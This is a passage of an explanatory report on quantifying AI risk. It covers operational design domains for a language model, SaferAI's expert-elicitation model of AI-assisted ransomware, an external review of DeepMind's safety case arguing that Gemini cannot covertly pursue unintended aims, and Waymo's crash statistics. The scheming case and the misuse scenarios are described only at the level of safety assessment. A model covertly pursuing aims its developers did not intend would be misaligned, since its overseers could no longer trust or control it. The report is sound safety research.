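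Finally, the supplier may change the model without the base's agreement. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model omits a lane from fewer than 1 list in 200, the base needs 598 complete lists in a row, which takes seven months at about 1,000 lists a year. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the count restarts each time and never reaches 598. The base can instead keep 598 old sets of work orders with checked answers and rerun them after each update. The result is valid as long as the old orders resemble the new ones and nobody has adjusted the instructions to suit the old set.

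### Fixing the use before estimating the failure rate

A failure probability for a language model is meaningful only when the use and its conditions are specified. Two uses of the same model on the base show how much the probability depends on these details.

Suppose that in the approved use the model omits a lane from 1 list in 200, or 5 lists a year, and that each omission leads to 10 extra encounters with people. The vehicle then has 2,050 encounters a year instead of 2,000. This 2.5 per cent increase adds about 0.0005 expected mishaps over ten years to the guarded vehicle's earlier total of about 0.02.

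Then a dispatcher starts asking the model whether to override an emergency stop, describing the scene in a sentence or two. About twice in ten years, the range sensor stops the vehicle for a person the detector has missed. If the model wrongly advises driving on in 1 of 20 such cases, and the dispatcher does so, the addition over ten years is:

2 stops × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.02 expected mishaps

That doubles the vehicle's risk and is 40 times the risk from the lane list. The model's supplier could not have calculated either figure, because both depend on how the base uses the answers.

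One proposal is to borrow the operational design domain from vehicle engineering. For a language model, it would state the task, the inputs and the configuration instead of the weather and the time of day. Lee and colleagues recommend something close to this when they ask for safety claims that spell out the context, the limits of control and the assumptions about capability. For the lane list, the domain might look like this:

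| Item | Approved condition |
|---|---|
| Task | List every lane where a work order puts people on foot |
| Input | Typed work orders on the base's standard form, up to 30 pages |
| Configuration | One model version, one fixed instruction, no internet access |
| Use of the output | Route planning only, with the detector and range sensor switched on |
| Excluded | Advice on emergency stops, handwritten orders, all other questions |

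The base can now draw test cases from the domain and count errors. Enforcing the domain is harder than it is for a car, which can measure rain or darkness, because text has no such clear signal that a request falls outside the domain. The simplest remedy is to remove the chat window, so that software sends the forms to the model and accepts only lane numbers in return. A conventional program could also search the forms for lane numbers and flag any that the list omits. If that program works well, the base may not need the language model. Nagy and colleagues wanted engineers to ask at the start whether they needed one.

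Restricting a general-purpose model to a narrow domain removes the versatility people buy it for. Risk also varies within the domain. A 30-page bundle may produce more omissions than a single page, so the engineers still have to estimate the omission rate for each separately.

### Claude in Maven and the Chinese ship

The 2026 US campaign against Iran shows why investigators need to separate a model's errors from uses outside its purpose. The US military reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Palantir's Maven system. The accounts of the Minab school strike described earlier point to an outdated database entry, and some also point to staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. They do not trace the strike to a false statement by Claude. A model that summarised the entry faithfully would have repeated that the site was military, and would have passed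 a test of its summaries.

If staff did rely on the system to find outdated records, they needed to know how often it flags them, which an error rate for summaries would not have shown. Whether they used the system outside its purpose depends on what the military had approved the system to do and what the military had told them, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

The other case is an intelligence report, reportedly written with a chatbot, that wrongly flagged a Chinese ship. An error of this kind can arise in at least four ways:

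- The analyst supplied accurate documents, and the chatbot misread them or invented a detail. This is model error.
- The documents were wrong, and the chatbot repeated them.
- The analyst supplied no documents and consulted the chatbot as if it were a shipping database. This is use outside the tool's purpose, unless someone had tested and approved it for that.
- Someone released the draft without comparing it with the sources.

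Several of these can occur together. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the request, the documents, the model version and the first draft. Repeating the request 100 times with the same version would also help. If the false claim appeared in 30 of the drafts, ordinary testing should have caught it. A better model would help most in the first case, while the others call for better records, access limits or checking. A single count of "AI errors" would not show which of these remedies an organisation needs.

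### SaferAI's method

A language model can also do harm while working exactly as its user wishes, if the user is a criminal. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three terms: how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. The supply vehicle's 0.04 came from the same kind of multiplication, but here people start the chain on purpose, and the language model may change all three terms.

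The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a form of attack. The lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, from which the team selected nine.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
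4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do. For now these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty and no harder.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of yearly losses.

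For a chain of necessary steps, the probability of success is the product of the conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given step 2) × …

If an attack can succeed by either of two independent routes, with probabilities A and B, its overall chance of success is A + B − A × B. An attacker who tries one route with a 30 per cent chance of success and another with a 20 per cent chance will succeed 44 per cent of the time.

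This design partly solves the problem that models keep changing. Experts estimate the link between test scores and risk once, and each new model then needs only a new score. The method stops working when a model solves the hardest task, because the benchmark can't distinguish that model from a more capable one.

### One ransomware model

The companion report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the nine scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of them, in which criminals in the middle of a five-level skill scale break into a small company through software exposed to the internet. The criminals encrypt the company's data and threaten to publish it.

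The model has ten factors, and their values come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Values without AI | Incident data and case studies, with corrections from an expert reviewer |
| What AI can do | Measured: 55% of tasks on the Cybench benchmark and 12.5% on BountyBench |
| Difficulty of the tasks | Fastest human solving time for Cybench; rankings by a language model for BountyBench, which an expert partly checked |
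| Effect of AI on each factor | Judgement of nine cybersecurity experts |

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The two scores, both from 2025, are the only direct measurements of AI in the risk model, and they measure performance on test tasks rather than in actual crimes. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), which matters in some of the other scenarios.

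The experts had to supply the rest. SaferAI approached 43, and nine accepted. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty, all with a range and a reason. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

Invented values show how such estimates combine:

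| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $48 million | $216 million |

No factor more than doubles, but the loss grows 4.5 times because the factors are multiplied. Errors in the factors multiply too. If each of the four values with AI is 1.5 times too high, the true loss is about $43 million, which is less than the loss without AI.

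SaferAI consulted human experts but, because their time is scarce, also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large. The mean of the results based on human estimates was also above the middle half of those results, because a minority of very high values raised it.

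Some individual answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should normally state wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine.

The baseline has somewhat better support. In a test described in the methodology paper, the team replaced three of twelve baseline probabilities with false ones before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he might have missed a subtler error.

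In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk is higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and offer them so that experts can see which factor they disagree about. The method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier crimes may attract more criminals. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about an average, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total risk where a few rare disasters cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those disasters separately.

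### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

An earlier framework, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, April 2025), covers more hazards in less detail. It starts from a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace accident sequences and estimate their frequency, and explains why that method needs changes. An analyst can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Unlike power equipment, an AI system may also find a path to harm that the analyst did not include.

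Their analysts therefore begin with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, record their assumptions, and assign likelihood and severity to broad bands that can each span a factor of ten or more. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. SaferAI instead estimates every step of an attack.

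SaferAI's team considers the framework systematic but warns that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The team's own nine scenarios are easier to manage, but they are skewed towards crimes that are already common, so an entirely new kind of attack could be missing. A developer could reasonably use the broad framework to search for hazards and the detailed one for the few that matter most.

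Like the bands of the American risk matrix, these bands can hide large changes in risk. Each spans a factor of ten, so a rise from $15 million to $67 million might not change the grade. But human and simulated experts can differ by more than a factor of ten, so a finer scale would show differences that the evidence cannot support.

Neither approach has the record that nuclear engineers can draw on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, counts only a few publications as a foundation for the field.

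### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Developers of the most capable models have begun to publish safety cases, and one of these cases has had an outside engineering review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found the published case lacked several documents that engineers in other industries would expect.

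The first gap was the lack of a clear definition of the system. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its memory, tools, guardrails and the software that lets it act. The case did not give the number of copies in use or explain what would happen after an update. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. The supply vehicle's two uses of one language model differed fortyfold in risk, and the difference in scope between DeepMind and Google could affect risk far more.

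The case also had no quantitative target, so a reader cannot judge whether a given test result is good enough. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case did not grade the system's criticality either, so it set no level of rigour for the evidence.

The last gap was the lack of a summary of residual risk. DeepMind listed weaknesses in its argument but expected it to hold for the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind had accepted these risks, but it had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable. A risk owner in the military scheme described earlier would have had no statement of residual risk to sign.

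These findings cover only what DeepMind published, and further documents may exist. The reviewers could not establish whether the company used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Some of the reviewers work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative modelling, but anyone can check these omissions against the published case.

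### Bringing residual risk into safety cases

The reviewers propose a sequence familiar from brake engineering. A developer would define the system, list its hazards, set a target for each, and link every safety requirement to a test with a stated level of statistical confidence. The developer would then show that the risk remaining from each hazard after mitigation is below its target, and state which model version and conditions the safety case covers.

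Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that risk assessment should begin before training and continue until the system is retired, and that the safety case should record it. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that consist mainly of tests on a finished model. In their view, an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. With early assessment, a developer worried that a model could help someone make biological weapons might change the training data, instead of discovering the capability afterwards and arguing that the safeguards will contain it.

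An obvious objection to quantification is that many of the probabilities would be spurious. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. The DeepMind reviewers considered scoring numerically how strongly each test supported the company's claims, but reported only grades such as "weak" and "moderate" because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. It is hard to see how a developer could derive a credible residual-risk figure from such evidence.

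Supporters of numerical estimates reply that verbal forecasts depend on the same guesses but leave them unstated. If a model predicts that AI will raise losses tenfold and yearly losses do not change, analysts know that something in the model is wrong. A forecast that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is persuasive for frequent harms such as fraud and ransomware, where losses accumulate every year. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because many years without one are compatible with both a low estimate and one a hundred times higher.

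A safety case can reduce the danger by stating where every number comes from. The rate at which the base's model omits lanes would come from counting its errors on known work orders. The chance that a dispatcher misuses the model would be a judgement, with a range. It is legitimate to multiply the two, but the result is no more certain than the judgement, and the risk owner should see both.

Some harms are too severe to leave to such estimates. Touzet and colleagues recommend firm guarantees against these unacceptable events and probabilities for the rest, a combination they found in all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance. They accept that current language models are too opaque to provide strong guarantees themselves. On the supply vehicle, conventional software would have to provide the guarantee by preventing both the model and any dispatcher following its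 advice from overriding an emergency stop while the range sensor still detects something in front.

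## Checking the risk estimate after deployment

Once the supply vehicles are in service, every encounter with a person tests the risk estimate the base relied on when it accepted them. A fleet of 100 guarded vehicles encounters about 200,000 people a year. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, as the engineers predicted, the fleet should log about 20 misses a year. Suppose it logs 45 misses in a year and no injuries.

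### Comparing the count with the prediction

If misses occur independently and at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 20, the probability of exactly k misses is:

P(k) = e^(−20) × 20^k / k!

The probabilities of 45 or more misses add up to about 1 in a million, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The count does not show which assumption failed. The detector may be worse than the tests suggested, the depots may have had more fog, or staff may have started logging events they used to ignore. If the log is right, the best estimate of the miss rate is now 1 in 4,400, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 6,100 to 1 in 3,300.

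The base should decide in advance how many misses will make it act. A limit of 29 would cause a false alarm in about 3 per cent of years. It would catch a detector with twice as many misses as predicted 97 per cent of the time, and one with 50 per cent more misses than predicted 60 per cent of the time. If the base checks more often, each check needs a lower chance of a false alarm. Separate monthly checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 46 per cent chance of causing at least one in a year.

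Counting mishaps would reveal the problem much more slowly. The guarded fleet should have about 0.2 mishaps a year, or 0.46 if the detector misses 2.25 times as many people and the guard stops the same share. The chance of a year without a mishap would then be 63 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the prediction were right. A year without a mishap is therefore almost no evidence that the prediction is right, and at the predicted rate the fleet would take about a century to reach 20 expected mishaps.

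The count is only useful if the base can detect the misses. It finds most of them when the range sensor stops a vehicle for someone the detector did not report. The same log contains about 1,200 needless stops a year, so someone has to review video of about 60 stops to find each miss. The log also omits people who step aside early and cases where mud has disabled both sensors. If it captures only 60 per cent of misses, a predicted 20 misses should produce 12 entries. A count of 20 entries would appear to match the prediction but would mean about 33 misses. The base can estimate the percentage captured by comparing the log with footage from a camera on the depot wall for a sample of hours.

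The distribution of misses across vehicles also matters. Each vehicle is expected to average one miss every five years. If all 100 vehicles are alike, the chance that any of them has four misses in one year is below 1 per cent, so four misses from one vehicle suggest a fault in that vehicle, such as a loose camera mount, rather than a bad detector.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit attached, chosen to show whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. The American standard for autonomous products, UL 4600, uses the term in this sense. For the fleet, the indicators might be:

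| Indicator | Prediction | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a year | 20 | 29 | Walking pace until engineers have a new estimate |
| Detector and guard fail together, per year | 1 | 4 | Investigate each case; stop the fleet at the limit |
| Share of encounters in fog or at night | 4% | 5% | Recalculate the overall miss rate |
| Needless stops a year | 1,200 | 1,300 | Inspect the range sensors and recalculate the risk from false stops |

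The third indicator can give a warning before the detector misses anyone, because it tracks drift in the operational profile rather than the detector's performance.

Engineers can also add software that detects unfamiliar inputs, usually by comparing the network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images. Suppose 200 of the year's encounters are unfamiliar, and the software flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It then raises 190 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones. That number is acceptable for choosing which images to label next, but too high for the vehicle to stop at every flag. The software can also flag images that the detector handles correctly and miss some that it gets wrong. For example, a newly painted forklift can look unfamiliar without causing an error, while a crouching loader can resemble the sacks in the training images.

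### Leaving the operational design domain

A monitor can check more directly whether the vehicle is still in the conditions for which engineers designed it. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define these limits as measurable ranges. They divide fog, for instance, into five classes by visibility, the worst being below 60 metres. They then use simulation runs to refine the limits automatically. The results warrant scepticism. For one range of sun angles, a learned rule places the car within its limits when the vehicle lighting is below about 60 lux and outside them when the lighting is brighter. One would expect the opposite, so the rule may reflect the simulator more than real road conditions.

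The vehicle also needs a safe response when it is outside the domain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a driverless taxi that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. The taxi stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, a car trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people reported back pain. Stopping is usually safe on the supply vehicle's quiet routes, but the base should check whether that holds on a ramp or at a crossing.

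Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance go further and calculate risk while the car is moving. Measurements of the surroundings feed a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The supply vehicle shows why the uncertainty matters. In the earlier example with fog, both sensors miss a person in 1 of 250 million encounters in clear air and 1 of 25,000 in fog. If the vehicle is 90 per cent sure that the air is clear, the combined figure is:

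0.9 × 1/250,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/25,000 = about 1 in 250,000

The estimated risk is about 1,000 times the clear-air risk, so the vehicle should slow down even though fog is unlikely. The estimate still depends on failure rates from earlier tests, and it doesn't account for any cause, such as mud, that the engineers left out of the network.

### When to restrict the fleet

The base can restrict the fleet within minutes, but a new assessment may take weeks, so the two need different triggers. The base is justified in restricting the fleet as soon as the evidence suggests that the risk is higher than the level it accepted, even if nobody knows why. A new assessment is due whenever something the old one assumed changes, such as the route, the season's weather or the software, even if nothing has gone wrong.

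The risk level on the American matrix is a poor trigger for a new decision. With 45 misses a year, the expected mishaps per vehicle over ten years rise from 0.02 to about 0.046. The risk more than doubles, but both figures fall in the Probable category, so the risk owner would still see a High risk. A program that wants a new decision after such an increase has to base its trigger on the expected number of mishaps.

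Restrictions chosen after looking at the data can appear to work better than they do. Suppose 30 of the 45 misses happened in fog, which accounts for 4 per cent of encounters. Excluding fog would leave 15 misses in 192,000 encounters, or 1 in 12,800, which is better than the original claim. But the engineers picked fog because it had so many misses, and part of that excess may be due to chance. They should treat the new rate as a prediction and test it on the following year's log.

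### How much evidence survives retraining

The obvious response to 45 misses is to retrain the detector. Evidence about the surroundings still applies after retraining, including the recorded encounters, their labels, the weather records and most of the hazard analysis. The range sensor's failure rate also still applies, and only the count of clean encounters has to restart from zero.

Engineers can run the new version on the stored recordings of encounters in a few hours. Suppose the old version missed 10 people in 100,000 recordings. The new one finds 8 of them but misses 3 others, so it misses 5 in total. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still come out ahead by 8 to 3 or better 11 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the developers trained the new version on the recordings that the old one got wrong, because those recordings are no longer a fair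 test.

Assessors also have to remeasure how often the detector and the guard fail together. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 vehicles, 1,000 of the 20,000 misses shared a cause with guard failure. If retraining halves the misses but removes none of those 1,000, unguarded misses fall only from 1,019 to 1,009, and the vehicles are hardly any safer.

A fleet can collect new evidence much faster. While the old version drives, engineers can run the new version on live images without giving it control of the brakes. With 100 vehicles, collecting the 29,956 encounters that the zero-failure bound requires takes about eight weeks instead of 15 years. The base still has to find out about people whom both versions missed.

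### Waymo's record

The largest public record of this kind comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
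|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. A Poisson count of 3 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, the count is about 183 and the benchmark predicts 1,024, which gives a narrower interval of 79 to 85 per cent.

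The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark because it assumes that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

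The best outside check so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Two of the researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each account and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

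### Objections to the comparison

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues report a human rate of 1.27 for the San Francisco urban area. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its weighting towards busy districts. Waymo's rate is about a tenth of the higher benchmark and about half of the lower one, although the two studies count injuries differently. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, but the exact percentage reduction is less certain than its interval suggests.

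Empty vehicles also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes of human-driven vehicles, and vehicle occupancy explains about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount. This is good support for the overall conclusion, but it does not correct the injury figure.

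Companies also write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and compared the results with the separately recorded points of contact. The contact data showed the automated vehicle striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the accounts. Understanding AI's finding that human error caused most of 78 serious Waymo crashes relies on the same kind of account. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They still have to trust the mileage, and other operators publish little or none.

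The result also depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data count human drivers' crashes the same way. The pickup truck that fell from the freeway would therefore probably not count, nor would any other collision between drivers avoiding a stopped taxi.

Fatal crashes remain too rare for a firm conclusion. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a human fleet with that average would also have had none about one time in three. At the same rate, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so only a count of 0 or 1 would show a statistically significant reduction. Waymo says it has too few miles to report a separate fatality rate.

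The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and that it assesses every new release separately before deployment. The 271.3 million miles are therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software than about the current version.

### "Safer than a human driver"

Such a comparison could serve as an acceptance criterion, allowing a machine to operate once it causes less harm than the people it replaces. Waymo cites a serious argument for this, based on modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the model, society prevents more harm by deploying vehicles early, when they are slightly better than human drivers, than by waiting for much better ones.

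It is hard to choose which human drivers to compare an automated vehicle with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a vehicle can beat it without being safe. A sober, attentive driver in a new car is a harder standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 90 per cent lower than for newer human-driven vehicles and 92 per cent lower than for all drivers, so better cars explain little of the difference. The study did not separate out attentive drivers. Waymo does not treat its crash statistics as proof that its vehicles are safe enough and relies on its safety case for that claim.

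A fall in total injuries can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose human drivers in the depots injured 10 people a year, 9 of them walking and 1 a loader crouching beside a pallet. An unguarded automated fleet then injures 4 a year, 1 walking and 3 crouching. Injuries fall by 60 per cent, but the loaders' risk triples, and they would be right to object. Requiring that no group's risk rises can prevent this, although checking it for a small group takes a long record.

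Waymo's figures show this problem on a small scale. Teoh and colleagues found a crash ratio of 1.19 for cyclists, which looks worse than for human drivers, but it is based on 3 crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The result for cyclists looks favourable in Waymo's larger record, which counts only crashes with injuries and shows 9 involving cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65. No comparable figure exists for children near schools, and the 93 per cent reduction in injury crashes among all pedestrians does not isolate the risk to them. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car close to a primary school. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries and that federal investigators are examining whether the vehicle was cautious enough for the location.

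### The record in defence

Nothing comparable is public for military systems. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reports to Congress every year. In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director lists autonomy and AI among the technologies that test ranges, policy and staff must keep pace with. He accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario and that simulation, continuously checked against physical tests, has to fill the gap. He also wants to build diagnostics into software and use data from early versions in service. Those diagnostics could produce a log like the supply fleet's, but they are only planned and do not yet provide measured failure rates.

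Journalists have supplied much of what the public knows about specific failures. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before, and that another had hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In a test a few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats using software from the defence company Anduril had stopped during a Navy exercise in May. Anduril described such failures as a normal part of testing.

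Anduril has a point, since tests are meant to find failures before the equipment enters service. But nobody outside the programmes can tell whether the failures were frequent, because the public accounts do not give the number of hours or runs. Two accidents in 20 runs would be alarming, but the same number in 20,000 runs might be a lower accident rate than a crewed boat's.

A proposal in Congress would create a more systematic record of AI incidents. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the proposal, which is part of the House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill. A subcommittee released the draft on 27 May 2026, and the full committee was due to consider it on 4 June. The Department of Defense would have to set up a central programme to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents. An incident would include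 an event in which a system operates outside its approved limits or "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", so near misses would count. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could make protected reports.

That protection matters because a count of near misses falls when people are afraid to report them. As drafted, it would only protect a contractor who reports in good faith from adverse contract action based on that report alone. The summary also includes no duty to record how many hours each system operates. Without those hours, a rise from 20 incidents to 45 could mean that the systems had become more dangerous, or only that the department was using twice as many of them.

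## Whether trustworthiness belongs to the system or to the algorithm

In the supply fleet's log, the detectors missed 45 people in a year, more than twice the predicted number, but no vehicle injured anyone. An engineer who examined the detector would conclude that it had exceeded its promised miss rate, while one who examined the vehicle might conclude that it had worked, because the range sensor made up for the misses. The two could agree on the facts and still give the base commander opposite answers about whether the machine was trustworthy. Researchers are similarly divided over whether "trustworthy" describes a learned component or the whole system around it, and the choice affects what they test.

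### Definitions of trustworthiness

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terms, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". According to the notes to the definition, the term can apply to products, services, technology, data and organisations, so it fits both the detector and the vehicle. The definition does not specify whose expectations count. The loaders expect the vehicle not to hit them, while the depot manager also expects it to arrive on time, so a vehicle that stops for every shadow mainly fails to meet the manager's expectations.

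Another May 2025 annex by the TAID Working Group divides trustworthiness into many properties and takes many of their definitions from ISO documents. For example, it defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and dependability as the "ability to perform as and when required". Some properties describe a whole system, such as how quickly it recovers from an incident, while others describe a data set or a model. Under safety, the group lists protection against misuse, autonomy, certification and national sovereignty, but gives no metric for any of them. A supplier could document all of these properties without estimating how often a vehicle will hit a person.

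*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, comes closer to treating trustworthiness as a property of the system. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors first record what the application does and where people will use it. They then look for protective measures in the data, the AI component, its embedding in the wider application, and its operation. The criteria depend on the use, since a program that reads job applications needs different ones from a program that inspects car bodies.

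Engineers of dependable systems have an older definition. In a 2004 paper that set much of their vocabulary, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues defined dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby say their field treats "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability, with safety as one part of it. AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the goal and "trustworthiness" for the means to it. Some of the dispute is therefore about vocabulary. Two people can disagree about whether a detector is trustworthy because one means the result and the other means the quality of the training.

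*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) quotes a definition of a trustworthy entity as one with sufficient evidence "to support its claimed trustworthiness". The definition is circular, but its reference to evidence is useful. Something is trustworthy for a stated purpose if the evidence justifies relying on it for that purpose. It is harder to decide whether anyone can state the purpose and collect the evidence for an algorithm by itself.

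### Reliability, safety and trust

Reliability and safety are different properties. A supply vehicle with a flat battery is unreliable but will not run anyone over, and a vehicle that always arrives on time may do so by driving too fast past the loading bay. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. A safety claim therefore needs a judgement of what is acceptable as well as a measurement, and Habli asks to whom the risk is acceptable and what else those people have to consider. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 measures reliability, and it can form part of a safety claim only when combined with information about how many encounters occur, what injuries result and who bears the risk.

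*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify that reliance. A dispatcher who has watched the vehicle stop for 100 people in a row may well trust it, but so few successes are almost no evidence that it is trustworthy.

Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a distinction between two kinds of trust from the security expert Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend's character, but they trust the postal service because of its rules, management and the law. Bloomfield and Rushby think only the second kind is appropriate for AI, although chatbots that converse like people invite the first. They connect this view with work by Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that trust in AI requires an explicit contract stating what the system will do. If breaking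 the contract counts as a hazard, showing that a system is trustworthy becomes the familiar task of showing that it meets its safety requirements.

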